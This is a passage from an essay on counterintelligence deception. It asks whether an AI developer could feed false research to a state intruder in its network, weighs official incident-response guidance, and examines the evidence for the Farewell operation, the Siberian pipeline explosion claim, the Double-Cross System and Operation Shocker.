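# Feeding False Technology to a Discovered Spy: From the Farewell Dossier to AI Developers

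## What can a defender do after finding a spy in its network?

A defender that discovers a spy stealing its secrets can leave the spy's access in place and use it to pass along designs, research or software that look genuine but mislead or fail. The best-known example of this counterintelligence technique is the Farewell operation of the early 1980s, in which the CIA reportedly let Soviet collectors obtain doctored industrial technology. Companies that build advanced AI systems now hold secrets that foreign governments want, and they could use the same technique against an intruder in their networks. No AI developer is publicly known to have used it against a state.

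An invented case shows the choice such a company would face. A security analyst at an AI developer notices that a research engineer's account has been opening experiment write-ups at four in the morning, while the engineer sleeps. In the eleven weeks the logs cover, someone has read about 600 internal documents, packed them into encrypted archives and sent them to a rented server abroad. The analyst also finds malware on one machine that would let the intruder back in after a password change, and nobody knows whether other machines are infected. The intruder does not know that anyone has noticed. It has searched several times for the storage system that holds the company's newest model but, as far as the logs show, has not got in.

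That storage system holds the model weights, the learned numbers that contain an AI model's abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model with suitable software and hardware. The 600 documents instead contain algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research institute RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that an organisation generally cannot isolate such insights as a single digital object. They are spread across code, documentation, messages, experimental systems and people's heads.

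### The choices

A developer can try to remove the intruder immediately by disabling the engineer's account, wiping the infected machine and blocking the rented server. This stops the theft if the intruder has no other way in. If it does, the clean-up shows a professional adversary where it was careless, and the intruder lies low on a machine that nobody has examined. The *Eviction Strategies Tool* from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would class this quick clean-up as only "eradication", the removal of malware and other technical traces. It uses "eviction" for a coordinated removal of the intruder, planned so that it cannot come back.

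The developer could instead take no visible action and record everything the intruder does. Over the following days it would learn which other accounts the intruder uses, what the intruder searches for and where the archives go. Meanwhile, genuine documents would keep leaving the network.

A defender can confine the intruder to a sandbox, a controlled area that resembles the real network but holds nothing of value. The aim is to keep watching the intruder while preventing further losses. But the intruder may notice the move. Someone who has spent eleven weeks reading the research files knows what they looked like the day before, and skilled people need time to build a convincing copy and keep it up to date.

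Feeding the intruder false material is the only one of these responses meant to do damage inside the rival's own laboratory. The developer might plant a write-up of a training method that does not work, or doctored technology, which is a design, program or model altered so that it looks sound but fails or misleads whoever takes it. Lies alone would soon expose the deception, so the defender also has to accept the loss of some feed material, true information released deliberately so that the spy goes on trusting the channel. The work also takes up the time of good researchers, since few other people could write a wrong result that an expert would believe.

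Finally, the developer can go public, alone or with its government. In August 2025, 23 agencies from 13 countries issued a joint advisory exposing a Chinese state-sponsored campaign against telecommunications and other networks. NSA (2025), the US National Security Agency's announcement of the advisory, named three Chinese companies that the agency linked to the activity. The advisory listed internet addresses and malware fingerprints for defenders to search for. Such publicity helps other victims, who may not know they have been breached, but it also shows the intruders which addresses and malware to abandon. The agencies cautioned that the intruders might already have stopped using some of the addresses, the oldest of which dated from August 2021.

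A defender can use several of these responses in turn, but watching, confining and feeding have to come first because they depend on the intruder believing it is unobserved. A visible eviction or a press release permanently ends that belief. The invented developer might watch for ten days to map the routes in, then steer the stolen account towards a copy of the research files and leave false write-ups there for two months. It might then cut every route in a single night and publish the malware's fingerprints a week later. It could instead evict the intruder after the tenth day, which is close to what official guidance recommends.

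### Intelligence gain and loss

Intelligence services weigh what a defender learns by leaving an adversary in place against what the adversary takes while it stays, a calculation they call intelligence gain and loss. In the invented case, the first few days of watching are very valuable because they might reveal a second piece of malware and two more stolen accounts, and an eviction that missed those would have failed. By the third week, each night's log looks much like the last, so the defender learns little new. The losses don't taper off in the same way, and they can jump depending on what the intruder happens to reach next.

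The defender's options also depend on the kind of secret. Weights sit in large files, and copying them takes time and produces detectable traffic. A developer watching an intruder can therefore decide in advance to evict the intruder as soon as anyone touches the storage system. No comparable limit exists for insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough to convey one. By the time an analyst sees that the intruder has opened an important document, the intruder has read it. Open-ended watching is therefore a poor choice wherever live research is within reach, and it may be better to confine the intruder early, even at some risk that the intruder notices. Eviction also protects insights less well, since a sponsor that loses its network access may still have a source on the staff who can pass them on.

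Both estimates are shaky in practice. The defender sees only what happens on the machines it monitors, and a log that shows no activity may mean that the intruder has moved to one it doesn't monitor. The intruder may also be watching the defender. In their 2025 advisory, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warned that the Chinese groups often break into mail servers and administrators' accounts to look for signs that someone has found them. If a response team plans its next step over company email, the intruder may read the plan. Such a leak can spoil the timing of an eviction. It does far more harm if the defender is feeding the intruder false research, because the rival then knows which documents to distrust and can infer that the others are true.

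### Official guidance on delay

Government guidance on handling intrusions has long accepted, reluctantly, some delay in containing them. The standard American reference comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose advice private firms follow voluntarily. Its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (revision 2, August 2012) acknowledged that some organisations redirect an attacker to a sandbox, usually to gather more evidence, and told response teams to consult their lawyers first. It ruled out every other way of monitoring an attacker. It warned that an organisation that knowingly let a compromise continue might be liable if the attacker used the same machines to attack someone else. NIST also called delayed containment dangerous because the attacker could gain further privileges or spread to other systems.

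*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the third revision, replaced that guide in April 2025. It keeps the earlier points about the sandbox, lawyers and danger, but the corresponding passage does not repeat the ban on other monitoring. That omission may mean little, because the new edition leaves out much detailed procedure on the ground that such detail now changes too quickly for a fixed document. The revision advises organisations to choose a strategy by balancing quick recovery against the need to observe the attacker or investigate more thoroughly. Nelson and colleagues note that response and recovery usually took a day or two when NIST wrote the earlier guide, and that recovery now often takes weeks or months. The old rule had become hard to follow, because a team that spends weeks mapping an intrusion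 knowingly leaves compromised machines in service during that time.

CISA's *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021), written for federal civilian agencies, tells defenders to build as complete a picture of the compromise as they can to avoid "tipping off" the adversary, while weighing the risk of letting the adversary stay until they know its full extent. Before removing anything, they should have accounted for every way the intruder could return and keep collecting information, because intruders often keep several hidden ways in and can return to areas the defender has already cleaned. CISA permits sandboxing, but only for security teams with mature capabilities.

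Allied governments give the same advice in stronger terms. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2020), in an advisory with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, told responders to collect logs and other evidence before acting, and then to act without revealing the discovery. Security Magazine, summarising that advisory, listed common mistakes, including blocking the adversary's servers pre-emptively, which makes defenders lose sight of the adversary, and resetting passwords early, which achieves little against someone who probably holds several sets. In the 2025 advisory on the Chinese campaign, the Centre and its partners go further, saying that a lasting eviction may require understanding all of the intruder's access and then removing it all at once. Partial measures may alert the intruder, and action on one victim's network may lead it to strengthen its hold on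 others.

The instructions that CISA issued after the SolarWinds compromise, in which Russian state hackers entered government and company networks through a widely used network-management program, show how disruptive a full eviction is. Goldstein (2021), in *CISA Releases Eviction Guidance to Help Organizations Remove Russian State-Sponsored Threats*, said the purpose was to make it less likely that the intruder would keep a foothold. CISA's *Eviction Guidance for Networks Affected by the SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* sets out preparatory, eviction and follow-up phases, whose steps must be carried out in order. In the eviction phase, administrators first disconnect the whole network from the internet. They then reset, twice, the master account that supports logins across a Windows network, rebuild affected machines, change essentially every password and key, and restart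 every server and workstation. Further work on administrators' accounts takes another 60 days. At the end, senior managers still receive an estimate of the remaining risk, because nobody can be certain that the intruder has gone. For an AI developer whose customers reach its models over the internet, disconnecting the network could by itself cause an outage.

CISA has since tried to make the planning easier. Its *Eviction Strategies Tool Released* (2025) announced free software that matches an intruder's observed methods with countermeasures. The software draws on a catalogue of more than 100 countermeasures, each with a note of its risks.

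Official guidance therefore supports a pause so that responders can evict the intruder properly or collect evidence, and the pause should end once they have done so. CISA's playbook suggests that advanced agencies might also divert an intruder to decoy systems, or plant fictitious records and fake accounts as alarms, but these measures are meant to study the intruder and slow it down. A developer that kept a channel open for months to mislead a foreign laboratory would run the risk NIST describes for a purpose that none of these documents considers.

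### What deception is for

The fullest public vocabulary for deceiving intruders comes from MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation. Its framework, Engage, groups a defender's work under five goals: Prepare, Expose, Affect, Elicit and Understand. MITRE's *The Engage Matrix* describes Prepare and Understand as strategic. The defender decides beforehand what it wants from an operation and afterwards uses what it learned to improve its defences. The other three goals cover dealings with the intruder. Expose means revealing to the defender that an adversary is at work in the network, according to MITRE's definition as reproduced by the vendor CounterCraft. Affect means making the adversary's operation go worse, and Elicit means drawing the adversary into showing its tools, methods and interests.

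MITRE (2022) ties these goals to the principle that any action an adversary takes can make it vulnerable in ways it did not intend. For example, when the invented intruder searches for the model storage, it relies on results that the developer controls. A planted result could raise an alarm when opened (exposing), send the intruder to an empty server for a week (affecting), or offer the intruder a choice of projects and record which one it picks (eliciting).

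Commercial products have covered the three goals unevenly. When the framework was new, Stanley Barr, who led MITRE's work in this area, told SC Media that vendors concentrated on exposing, that some had solid products for affecting, and that very few were looking at eliciting. Experience with deception has therefore come mostly from exposing, the least ambitious of the three goals.

Engage's "affect" also ranges from wasting a few hours of an intruder's time to ruining its employer's research programme, and evidence that a deception can do one is little evidence that it can do the other. It is more useful to classify deceptions by whether they aim to detect, to waste time or to cause failure. Detection is the easiest to check. A defender plants canary data, such as a false password that no employee has any reason to use, or sets up a honeypot, a decoy system with no legitimate purpose. Touching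 either one sets off an alarm, and experimenters can count how often that happens. The deception doesn't have to last, since an intruder who recognises the decoy a minute after opening it has already set off the alarm.

It is harder to measure how much of an intruder's time a defender wastes, but researchers can test it by experiment. They can give one group of hired attackers a network with decoys and another group the same network without them, then compare the hours spent and the progress made. These trials are a limited guide to espionage, because a hired tester has a few days and a state service may have years. Against a state, the important measure is how much time, money and expertise the thief needs to tell true stolen material from false. A large service can divide that work among many analysts and do much of it at home, where the defender can't see it.

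For deception to cause a failure, the thief has to take the false material and believe it, its engineers have to build on it, their tests have to miss the flaw, and the flaw has to matter. The defender can see almost none of this. The victim has good reason to hide a failure, and ambitious research often fails without an enemy's help. Claims of success therefore tend to rest on the word of participants, usually given years later, and a high detection rate for decoy passwords is not evidence that those claims are true.

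## What did the Farewell operation do, and what is proven?

Much of the public record of the Farewell operation comes from Gus Weiss, the US National Security Council (NSC) staff economist who proposed it. *Duping the Soviets*, his 1996 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes the Soviet thefts and the American response. Some of his claims are documented, meaning that government records or people outside the deception support them. Others rest only on a participant's word, and a few are disputed because another witness or record contradicts them.

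### Line X and its shopping list

In 1970 the Soviet leadership set up Directorate T, a branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm, to collect Western science and technology. Its field officers were known within the KGB as Line X. They took advantage of détente, the easing of superpower relations in the 1970s, which brought Soviet delegations into American factories and laboratories. Weiss recalls a 100-person agricultural delegation in which about a third were known or suspected intelligence officers, and a visitor to Boeing who put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. In 1974, after a study that Weiss led, President Nixon barred exports of the most powerful American computers to communist countries. Soviet engineers then had to design such machines themselves, with the aid of whatever technology Line X could steal.

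Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, an engineer in Directorate T, evaluated the material Line X collected. In the spring of 1981 he began passing the directorate's files to the DST, France's domestic security service, under the code name Farewell. Oleson (2024), in *Farewell Dossier*, a retelling in the journal of an American association of former intelligence officers, traces the contact to a French electronics executive who had once helped Vetrov hide a drunken car accident in Paris. In Moscow, Vetrov exchanged shopping baskets with the wife of a French military attaché at a market. Weiss reports that he supplied 4,000 documents, while Oleson reports about 4,000 pages. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source at a summit in Ottawa in July 1981, and the CIA then received the papers.

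The dossier named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations and gave over 100 leads to people they had recruited. It also summarized what Directorate T had obtained and what it still wanted, which became known as the shopping list.

The US Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) explains how Soviet officials drew up such lists. Design bureaus in 12 defence industries sent requests to the Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons development. The commission turned them into formal requirements and assigned each to the KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) or another collector. Requirements could include a priority and a spending limit, and some named the Western firm or person that held the item. The commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases. It approved more than 50,000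 roubles, roughly $140,000 in 1980 purchasing power, for documents on the US space shuttle's control system.

Without such a list, a deceiver has to guess what the thief wants, and an item nobody requested may be ignored or arouse suspicion. The CIA could instead prepare something that a Soviet ministry had already requested, to the ministry's own specification, and in some cases place it with a supplier that Line X planned to approach. The item would also go to engineers who intended to use it. Vetrov's summaries of past thefts helped too, because they showed what genuine Western equipment the Soviets already had and could compare with a doctored version.

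The sources give different figures for how many of their requirements Soviet collectors met. Weiss writes that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements, while the Department of Defense reported that the Soviets met, wholly or in part, only about one-third of the commission's requirements each year. The figures may not be comparable, since Weiss seems to give a running total for Line X and the department an annual rate for all collectors. By either figure, many requests remained unmet, and the CIA could exploit them. The department did not identify its sources, and some of its detail may have come from Vetrov's papers, so its report can't be treated as a fully independent check on the dossier.

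### The plan and the loss of Vetrov

American officials had already tried a crude form of interference in the 1970s. Weiss recalls that they intercepted an embargoed computer on its way to Line X and filled the shipping container with sandbags. The Soviets would have discovered the trick when they opened the container.

In January 1982, Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States supply the items on the shopping list itself, after altering them so that they would appear genuine on arrival and fail later. The delay was essential, because if a machine failed its first test, the recipients would simply have returned it to the KGB with a complaint. Casey liked the proposal and, according to Weiss, Reagan was enthusiastic.

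The CIA ran the overseas side with the Department of Defense, and the FBI handled the work inside the United States. A CIA project leader and his colleagues studied Vetrov's papers alongside export licence applications and other intelligence, then found ways to put altered products in the path of Soviet collectors. American companies helped prepare the goods. Oleson, citing a 2006 interview with Jan Herring, says the task force bypassed senior CIA officials who doubted the plan. Weiss names none of the companies and gives no delivery dates.

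The historian Derek Leebaert, whom Oleson cites, describes one of the few specific deliveries in the literature. In his account, the president of Texas Instruments let the Soviets obtain one of the company's chip-testing machines in Rotterdam, after it had been altered to work normally for only a few months. Soviet industry did want such machines. According to the Department of Defense, the Soviets had a requirement in the early 1980s for an American memory-chip tester, and they obtained and copied one, saving several hundred person-years of work. This makes a chip tester plausible bait but does not confirm the Rotterdam story. It also shows that the Soviets were getting valuable genuine equipment in the same period.

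Few written records exist to check any of this against. Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who joined the NSC staff in January 1982, wrote a memoir that covers the operation. *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion*, a post on *Unredacted*, the blog of an American group called the National Security Archive that seeks the release of government records, reports Reed's statement that the officials who decided how to use the dossier left no written memoranda. The evidence that the plan existed is therefore the word of participants, with some support from press reports of the mid-1980s.

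The operation lost its source at about the time Weiss met Casey. Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in Moscow, wounded a woman who was with him, and was arrested. Oleson writes that Vetrov missed a meeting with his contact in February 1982, received a 12-year sentence, and then gave himself away as a spy in a careless letter to his wife. Weiss says instead that the investigation of the killing exposed him. The Soviets executed him in 1983, in January according to Oleson.

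Vetrov's arrest deprived the CIA of feedback as well as documents. He evaluated stolen technology, so he was unusually well placed to report whether the altered products were passing inspection, but he was in custody before many of them, if any, could have arrived. The list of requirements also began to go out of date, since the Soviets issued 3,000 to 5,000 new, amended or renewed ones a year. By January 1983 at the latest, the KGB knew that Vetrov had been spying, so it had reason to suspect anything it had recently acquired to fill a requirement in his files.

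### The effects Weiss claimed

Weiss lists the results in a few sentences, without naming a factory or giving a date. The table shows each claim and the evidence for it from outside the operation.

| Weiss's claim | Independent evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment | None found for the chips; 1986 press reports describe false data about American chips | Asserted by a participant |
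| Soviet engineers installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline | None found | Asserted by a participant |
| Defective plans disrupted output at chemical plants | None found | Asserted by a participant |
| Defective plans disrupted a tractor factory | None found | Asserted by a participant |
| The Pentagon planted misleading data on stealth and tactical aircraft | 1986 press reports, citing officials | Asserted by participants; contemporary press support |
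| The Pentagon planted misleading data on space defence | 1986 press reports; a 1994 official investigation confirmed a related deception plan | Related plan documented; delivery to Line X asserted |
| The Soviet space shuttle was a design that NASA had rejected | A 1985 government paper credits genuine NASA documents | Disputed |

The industrial claims would be hard to verify even with access to Soviet archives. Weiss describes Soviet plants as badly organised, with poor quality control, so a chemical works could have lost output without CIA sabotage. Oleson reports Leebaert as saying that when a factory broke down, the Soviets blamed its manager. If so, the records of a successful sabotage might look like those of ordinary mismanagement. It is also unclear how much Weiss knew at first hand, since his notes cite Peter Schweizer's 1995 book *Victory*, which had already described parts of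 the operation.

The claims about misleading data have better support. In March 1986 the magazine *Aviation Week & Space Technology* reported that the Pentagon and CIA were running a disinformation programme. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), the magazine quoted officials involved and said the programme covered 15 to 20 projects, including stealth aircraft, the Navy's Advanced Tactical Aircraft and the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's proposed shield against nuclear missiles. Time's *Sorry, Wrong Numbers* also listed high-speed microchips and said the Pentagon had been misrepresenting publicly available technical data for more than two years. These subjects closely match those on Weiss's list, and he cites the *Aviation Week* report. But the reports do not establish that altered material travelled through Line X, the channel Vetrov had exposed, because a false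 figure in a public document can mislead any foreign reader.

The Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says* reported in 1993 that four former Reagan officials had told the New York Times that the missile-defence project rigged a crucial test in 1984 and faked other data. They said the deception had helped persuade Moscow to spend tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a review of the test records by Congress's auditors at the GAO, confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits to mislead the Soviets. It also found that the Pentagon had dropped the plan before the third of four tests, and that the interceptor really had hit its target in the fourth, the 1984 test that the officials said was rigged. No comparable public audit has examined the factories and chips in Weiss's account.

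The shuttle claim fits poorly with the government's own evidence. Weiss says the Soviet shuttle was a rejected NASA design, and his notes list a conversation with James Fletcher, the head of NASA. But the Department of Defense reported in 1985 that the Soviets had acquired genuine NASA documents and contractor studies from the mid-1970s to the early 1980s. These covered the American shuttle's airframe, materials, flight computers and propulsion, and the department said they had saved Soviet industry years of research on a very similar vehicle. Much of that material would have reached Moscow before Weiss proposed the operation. Oleson counts the shuttle among the operation's successes and says it never flew, but the Soviet shuttle Buran completed an uncrewed orbital flight in November 1988.

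### Was it "never detected"?

Weiss writes that the programme had great success and "was never detected". He had proposed the plan, so he had an interest in calling it a success, and his article ends by suggesting that Farewell deserves a footnote in the history of how the Cold War ended. He also does not explain how he could have known that the programme was never detected. With Vetrov gone, the Americans might have heard nothing from Directorate T even if its evaluators had found the alterations. Weiss had argued from the start that the plan would succeed even if the Soviets found out, so he could have counted it as a success either way.

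Reed, his NSC colleague, gives a different account. In *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'*, a 2004 Moscow Times report on Reed's memoir, he says the Soviets eventually realised they had been stealing bogus technology and could no longer tell sound equipment from bad. Oleson repeats a documentary's claim that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, told the KGB that the United States might be feeding it false shuttle data. This claim is second-hand and hard to check. Mikhail Leontyev, a KGB veteran, told a reporter that the service thoroughly checked its secret purchases, but he had its reputation to protect and gave no example of a fake it had caught.

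Weiss's own article provides a simpler objection to the claim that the operation was "never detected". He says that *Aviation Week* reported the programme, and anyone in Moscow could have read the magazine in 1986. From then on, "never detected" can mean at most that the Soviets failed to identify particular altered products. Weiss and Reed may both be right if the KGB missed the alterations in 1982 and worked out the general scheme later. The claim that the whole operation went undetected is disputed.

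### The Siberian pipeline explosion

The most famous claim about Farewell comes from Reed's memoir, *At the Abyss*, published in March 2004, and does not appear in Weiss's article. Reed wrote that the Soviets wanted software to control a new gas pipeline and that, after the Americans refused to sell it, a KGB operative went to steal it from a Canadian supplier. In his account, Vetrov's information had forewarned American intelligence, which altered the software with the supplier's help. The program was to run normally for a while and then change pump speeds and valve settings until the pressure burst the pipeline's joints and welds.

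Reed called the result "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space" and dated it to the summer of 1982. By his account, infrared satellites detected the blast, and American air defence commanders feared that it was a missile launch or a small nuclear detonation. The Air Force's intelligence chief estimated it at three kilotons, about a fifth of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. Weiss then told his NSC colleagues not to worry.

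In this account, Reed witnessed the alarm, but the reassurance came from Weiss. William Safire also credited Weiss with engineering a huge explosion in Siberia, in a column the Taipei Times (2004) carried a month before the book appeared. Safire had worked down the hall from Weiss in the Nixon White House. Both published versions came from former colleagues of Weiss, who had died in November 2003 and could not answer questions about either.

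Weiss's 1996 article mentions flawed turbines on a gas pipeline but no software and no explosion. Secrecy could explain the omission, since Reed said that he had obtained the CIA's approval to publish details and the pipeline story had not come out before. Weiss also gave friends an unpublished monograph on the operation, so the article may not contain everything he had to say. Even so, he told readers of a CIA journal about sabotaged chips, turbines and factories but left out what would have been by far the most spectacular result.

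#### The Soviet denial

Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the Tyumen region of Siberia in 1982, called Reed's story rubbish. In The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*, he said that Reed must have meant an accident in April 1982, about 50 kilometres from the city of Tobolsk. A government commission had blamed the builders, who had left out the weights needed to hold the pipe down in marshy ground and a bend that would have let it expand. On a warm day the pipe rose out of the swamp and expanded. It contracted in the cold night and snapped, and the resulting fire ignited a parallel pipeline 12 metres away.

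Pchelintsev said that nobody was hurt, that the industrial city of Chelyabinsk went without gas for a day, and that workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day. Neither pipe was part of the export line to Western Europe. He knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year and said that he would have known of one because of his post.

As a former KGB officer, Pchelintsev has reasons to deny that the CIA fooled his service. But his account contains much more than Reed's that a researcher could check against Soviet records: a place, a month, a physical cause and the name of the city that lost its supply.

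#### Dates and mechanism

Published accounts place the explosion variously in April, in the summer and around Halloween of 1982. Reed told an interviewer that the software ran normally for four or five months before it malfunctioned, and Weiss did not propose the plan until January. If the CIA had altered the software, the KGB had stolen it and Soviet engineers had put it into service within about eight weeks, by the end of February, the failure would have come at the end of June at the earliest. For an explosion in April, the software would have had to be running by December 1981, before Weiss had spoken to Casey. Pchelintsev's April accident therefore cannot be the sabotage that Reed described unless one of the dates is wrong. A summer explosion is barely possible, and late October would leave more time, but Pchelintsev's testimony rules out a second blast in his region that year.

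The location of the explosion is also unclear. Reed said that the planners had expected leaks from Siberia to Germany, which implies a working export pipeline. Oleson describes that pipeline as under construction in late 1981, but elsewhere as already carrying gas west. He also puts the losses from the explosion at billions of dollars in hard currency. Customers in Western Europe should have noticed an interruption that costly, whereas the accident Pchelintsev described cut off one Soviet city for a day.

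There is also an engineering reason for doubt. Altered settings could burst a pipeline only if the compressors could raise the pressure beyond what the welds could bear and no relief valve or operator stopped the rise first. By Reed's account, even the planners were surprised when the welds blew apart. Without the software, the pipeline's control records or a report on the broken pipe, nobody can test whether the mechanism would have worked.

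#### The search for documents

The National Security Archive's *Unredacted* post retold the explosion largely as Reed had described it, then said the Archive had found no primary source or US government document on the event and had filed Freedom of Information Act requests. Oleson wrote in 2024 that the government had still released nothing to confirm the story. He quoted the political scientist Thomas Rid, who found no 1982 press reports of the explosion Reed described, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents in those years. Rid concluded in 2012 that the evidence was too thin to count the explosion as a proven case of a logic bomb, hidden code that does damage when a set condition occurs.

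The story's wide circulation adds little support, since many retellings lead back to Reed. Even writers hostile to the operation accepted the story, including Matt Bivens, whose *Farewell Dossier* in The Moscow Times condemned the operation as criminally reckless but took the explosion for granted. Pchelintsev's account makes a pipeline fire near Tobolsk in April 1982 plausible. The claim that American software destroyed a Siberian pipeline is disputed, and no public document supports it.

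### What the expulsions achieved, and what the deception achieved

There is much better evidence for the expulsions than for the sabotage. Weiss says Casey sent his deputy to Europe to brief allied governments about Line X, and that about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources were then expelled or compromised. Oleson counts 47 expulsions from France and another 150 from other countries over the following year, and says the KGB hurriedly recalled a further 200 officers. These totals depend on the accounts of former officials, but the Department of Defense's 1985 paper independently mentions mass expulsions from Paris in 1983. It also lists three Soviet agents whose spying ended in 1983 or 1984: a French engineer, a West German aircraft planner and a South African naval officer. Oleson credits Vetrov's information with exposing all three.

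None of this depended on the CIA altering products, because Vetrov's papers named the officers and gave leads to their agents, and governments could act on those names. The expulsions also hindered the deception, because each officer sent home was one fewer person to carry altered goods to Moscow. In France, Line X remained available as a channel for little more than a year after Weiss met Casey. Other routes stayed open. The Department of Defense noted that the GRU met between two and ten times as many requirements as the KGB for several important weapons ministries, and East European services also collected for Moscow.

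Weiss goes too far when he says that the heart of Soviet technology collection crumbled and would not recover. In 1985 the Department of Defense still estimated that Directorate T had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them abroad. It also estimated that the average number of requirements met was about 50 per cent higher in the early 1980s than in the late 1970s, though some of those figures may predate the expulsions. In 1988 the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reported a Pentagon study warning that the Soviets were rapidly catching up in weapons quality by using technology bought or stolen from the West. The Pentagon had an interest in making the Soviet threat look large, but its warnings are still difficult to reconcile with a permanent collapse, or with Reed's picture of a Soviet Union unable to trust anything it had stolen.

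The expulsions removed identifiable people and badly damaged Line X in Western Europe, at least for a time. The deception may have wasted Soviet money and spoiled some equipment, but nobody has published a verifiable figure for either. Such figures cannot be inferred from the Soviet Union's later technological troubles, because Moscow was under other pressures too. The dossier also prompted Washington to tighten technology export controls, and Weiss himself lists falling oil revenue and an already failing economy among the pressures.

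## What happened in other cases of feeding spies false material?

Vetrov's arrest left the CIA with no good way to tell whether Soviet engineers trusted the altered goods. Anyone who feeds false material to a spy faces the same problem. Britain largely solved it during the Second World War by reading the enemy's messages, but the people running the later operations described here had much weaker ways to check whether their material was trusted.

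| Operation | Who controlled the channel | Truth released | Check on belief | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-Cross, 1940–45 | MI5 ran the agents; a joint committee cleared their reports | A great deal, over several years | Intercepted German messages and, later, captured files | German forces waited near Calais after the Normandy landings |
| Shocker, from 1959 | The FBI ran the agent; the Joint Chiefs of Staff cleared each document | Thousands of classified pages, some of them misleading | Soviet questions, payments and continued contact | The FBI identified ten Soviet spies; the effect on weapons research is disputed |
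| Merlin, 2000 | The CIA, until its courier delivered the package | Real design information around deliberate flaws | Almost none | No known effect on Iran's programme |
| Macron campaign, 2017 | The campaign's digital staff | Some genuine logins, by the staff's account | None known | Hackers published the campaign's emails anyway |

### The Double-Cross System

From 1940 the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent agents to Britain by parachute, by boat and through neutral countries. Some gave themselves up, and MI5, the British Security Service, caught others. Wulf Schmidt, a Danish citizen, parachuted into Cambridgeshire in September 1940 and ate breakfast in a village café, where his trouble with British money aroused suspicion. MI5 was expecting him because a captured agent had revealed when he would land. Schmidt agreed to work for the British and sent his German controllers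 radio messages that MI5 had approved, and Germany awarded him the Iron Cross.

MI5 first wanted these double agents for counter-espionage. While the Abwehr believed it had a working network in Britain, it had less reason to build another. MI5 also learned from the Abwehr's instructions to the agents which spies would arrive next. British officials saw only later how useful the network could be for deception. By then the agents had a record of service, and the Abwehr was used to relying on them.

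They had earned that record with true information. From January 1941 the Twenty Committee decided how much of it they could send. The committee took its name from the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. John Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired its weekly meetings, which brought together MI5, the Secret Intelligence Service, the intelligence branches of the armed forces and officials responsible for home defence.

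Clearance usually began with a German question, perhaps about an airfield or a factory. The agent's MI5 case officer drafted a reply, and the department responsible for the information approved it, changed it or refused. The department had to weigh how much a true answer would help Germany against how much it would strengthen the agent's credibility. German reconnaissance photographs could disprove a false answer about an airfield, and the Abwehr might then start to doubt the agent and, after him, everyone connected with him. But if departments refused everything, the agent could send only trivia, and the Abwehr would soon lose interest in him.

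Careful timing could make a true report almost worthless. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom MI5 called Garbo, wrote to his German controllers about the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, in a letter postmarked before the landings but delivered after them. The Germans regretted the delay and praised his work. MI5 also faked physical evidence to support false reports. In January 1943 it staged an explosion at the de Havilland aircraft factory, which the Abwehr had sent another double agent, Eddie Chapman, to sabotage. Camouflage experts made the site look wrecked from the air, in case German aircraft came to check.

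British codebreakers showed MI5 whether the deception was working. They read the Abwehr's hand ciphers from 1940 and its main machine cipher from December 1941. When Pujol's controllers in Madrid forwarded his reports to Berlin by radio, the British could read the forwarded version and any comments on it. They learned whether Madrid had passed a report on, how it rated Pujol and whether Berlin had doubts, so they could fix a weak story in the next message.

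The system's greatest test came in June 1944. Three days after the Normandy landings, Pujol reported that they were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Allied investigators later found his report in the files of the German High Command, and strong German forces stayed near Calais for weeks. Pujol can't take all the credit, because German commanders already expected an attack at the narrowest part of the Channel, and the Allies supported his story with dummy landing craft and radio traffic from a fictitious army. Even so, historians can trace this falsehood from a British draft to a German headquarters, which nobody has done for any of the turbines or chips in Weiss's account of Farewell.

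The British also had the rare advantage of controlling practically every German agent in the country, so no loyal spy could contradict the double agents. Wartime censorship and closed borders made it hard for Germany to send anyone else to look. An intruder in a company's network is much less isolated, because it can compare a false document with hundreds of genuine ones.

### Operation Shocker

Joseph Cassidy, an American army sergeant with no training in espionage, pretended to spy for the Soviet Union for about two decades. David Wise, the journalist who uncovered the operation, described it in a 2000 interview with the American broadcaster C-SPAN. The FBI knew that Boris Polikarpov, a GRU officer, played volleyball on Thursday nights at a YMCA near the White House. In 1959 the bureau had Cassidy join the games and sit on the steps afterwards in his uniform. After six months Polikarpov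 asked him to dinner.

The slow start helped the deception. Soviet officers distrusted people who walked into an embassy offering secrets, because any such person might be a plant. According to Wise, the officers thought they had discovered Cassidy themselves, and it never occurred to them that the FBI had put him on the volleyball team.

Cassidy photographed documents and left the film in hollow imitation rocks for his handlers to collect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, approved every document. Many were marked secret or top secret, and some contained real secrets, because the Soviets would not have kept paying for worthless ones. Wise said in the interview that the total was 45,000 pages, but his publisher, Penguin Random House, says it was more than 4,500, so he may have misspoken.

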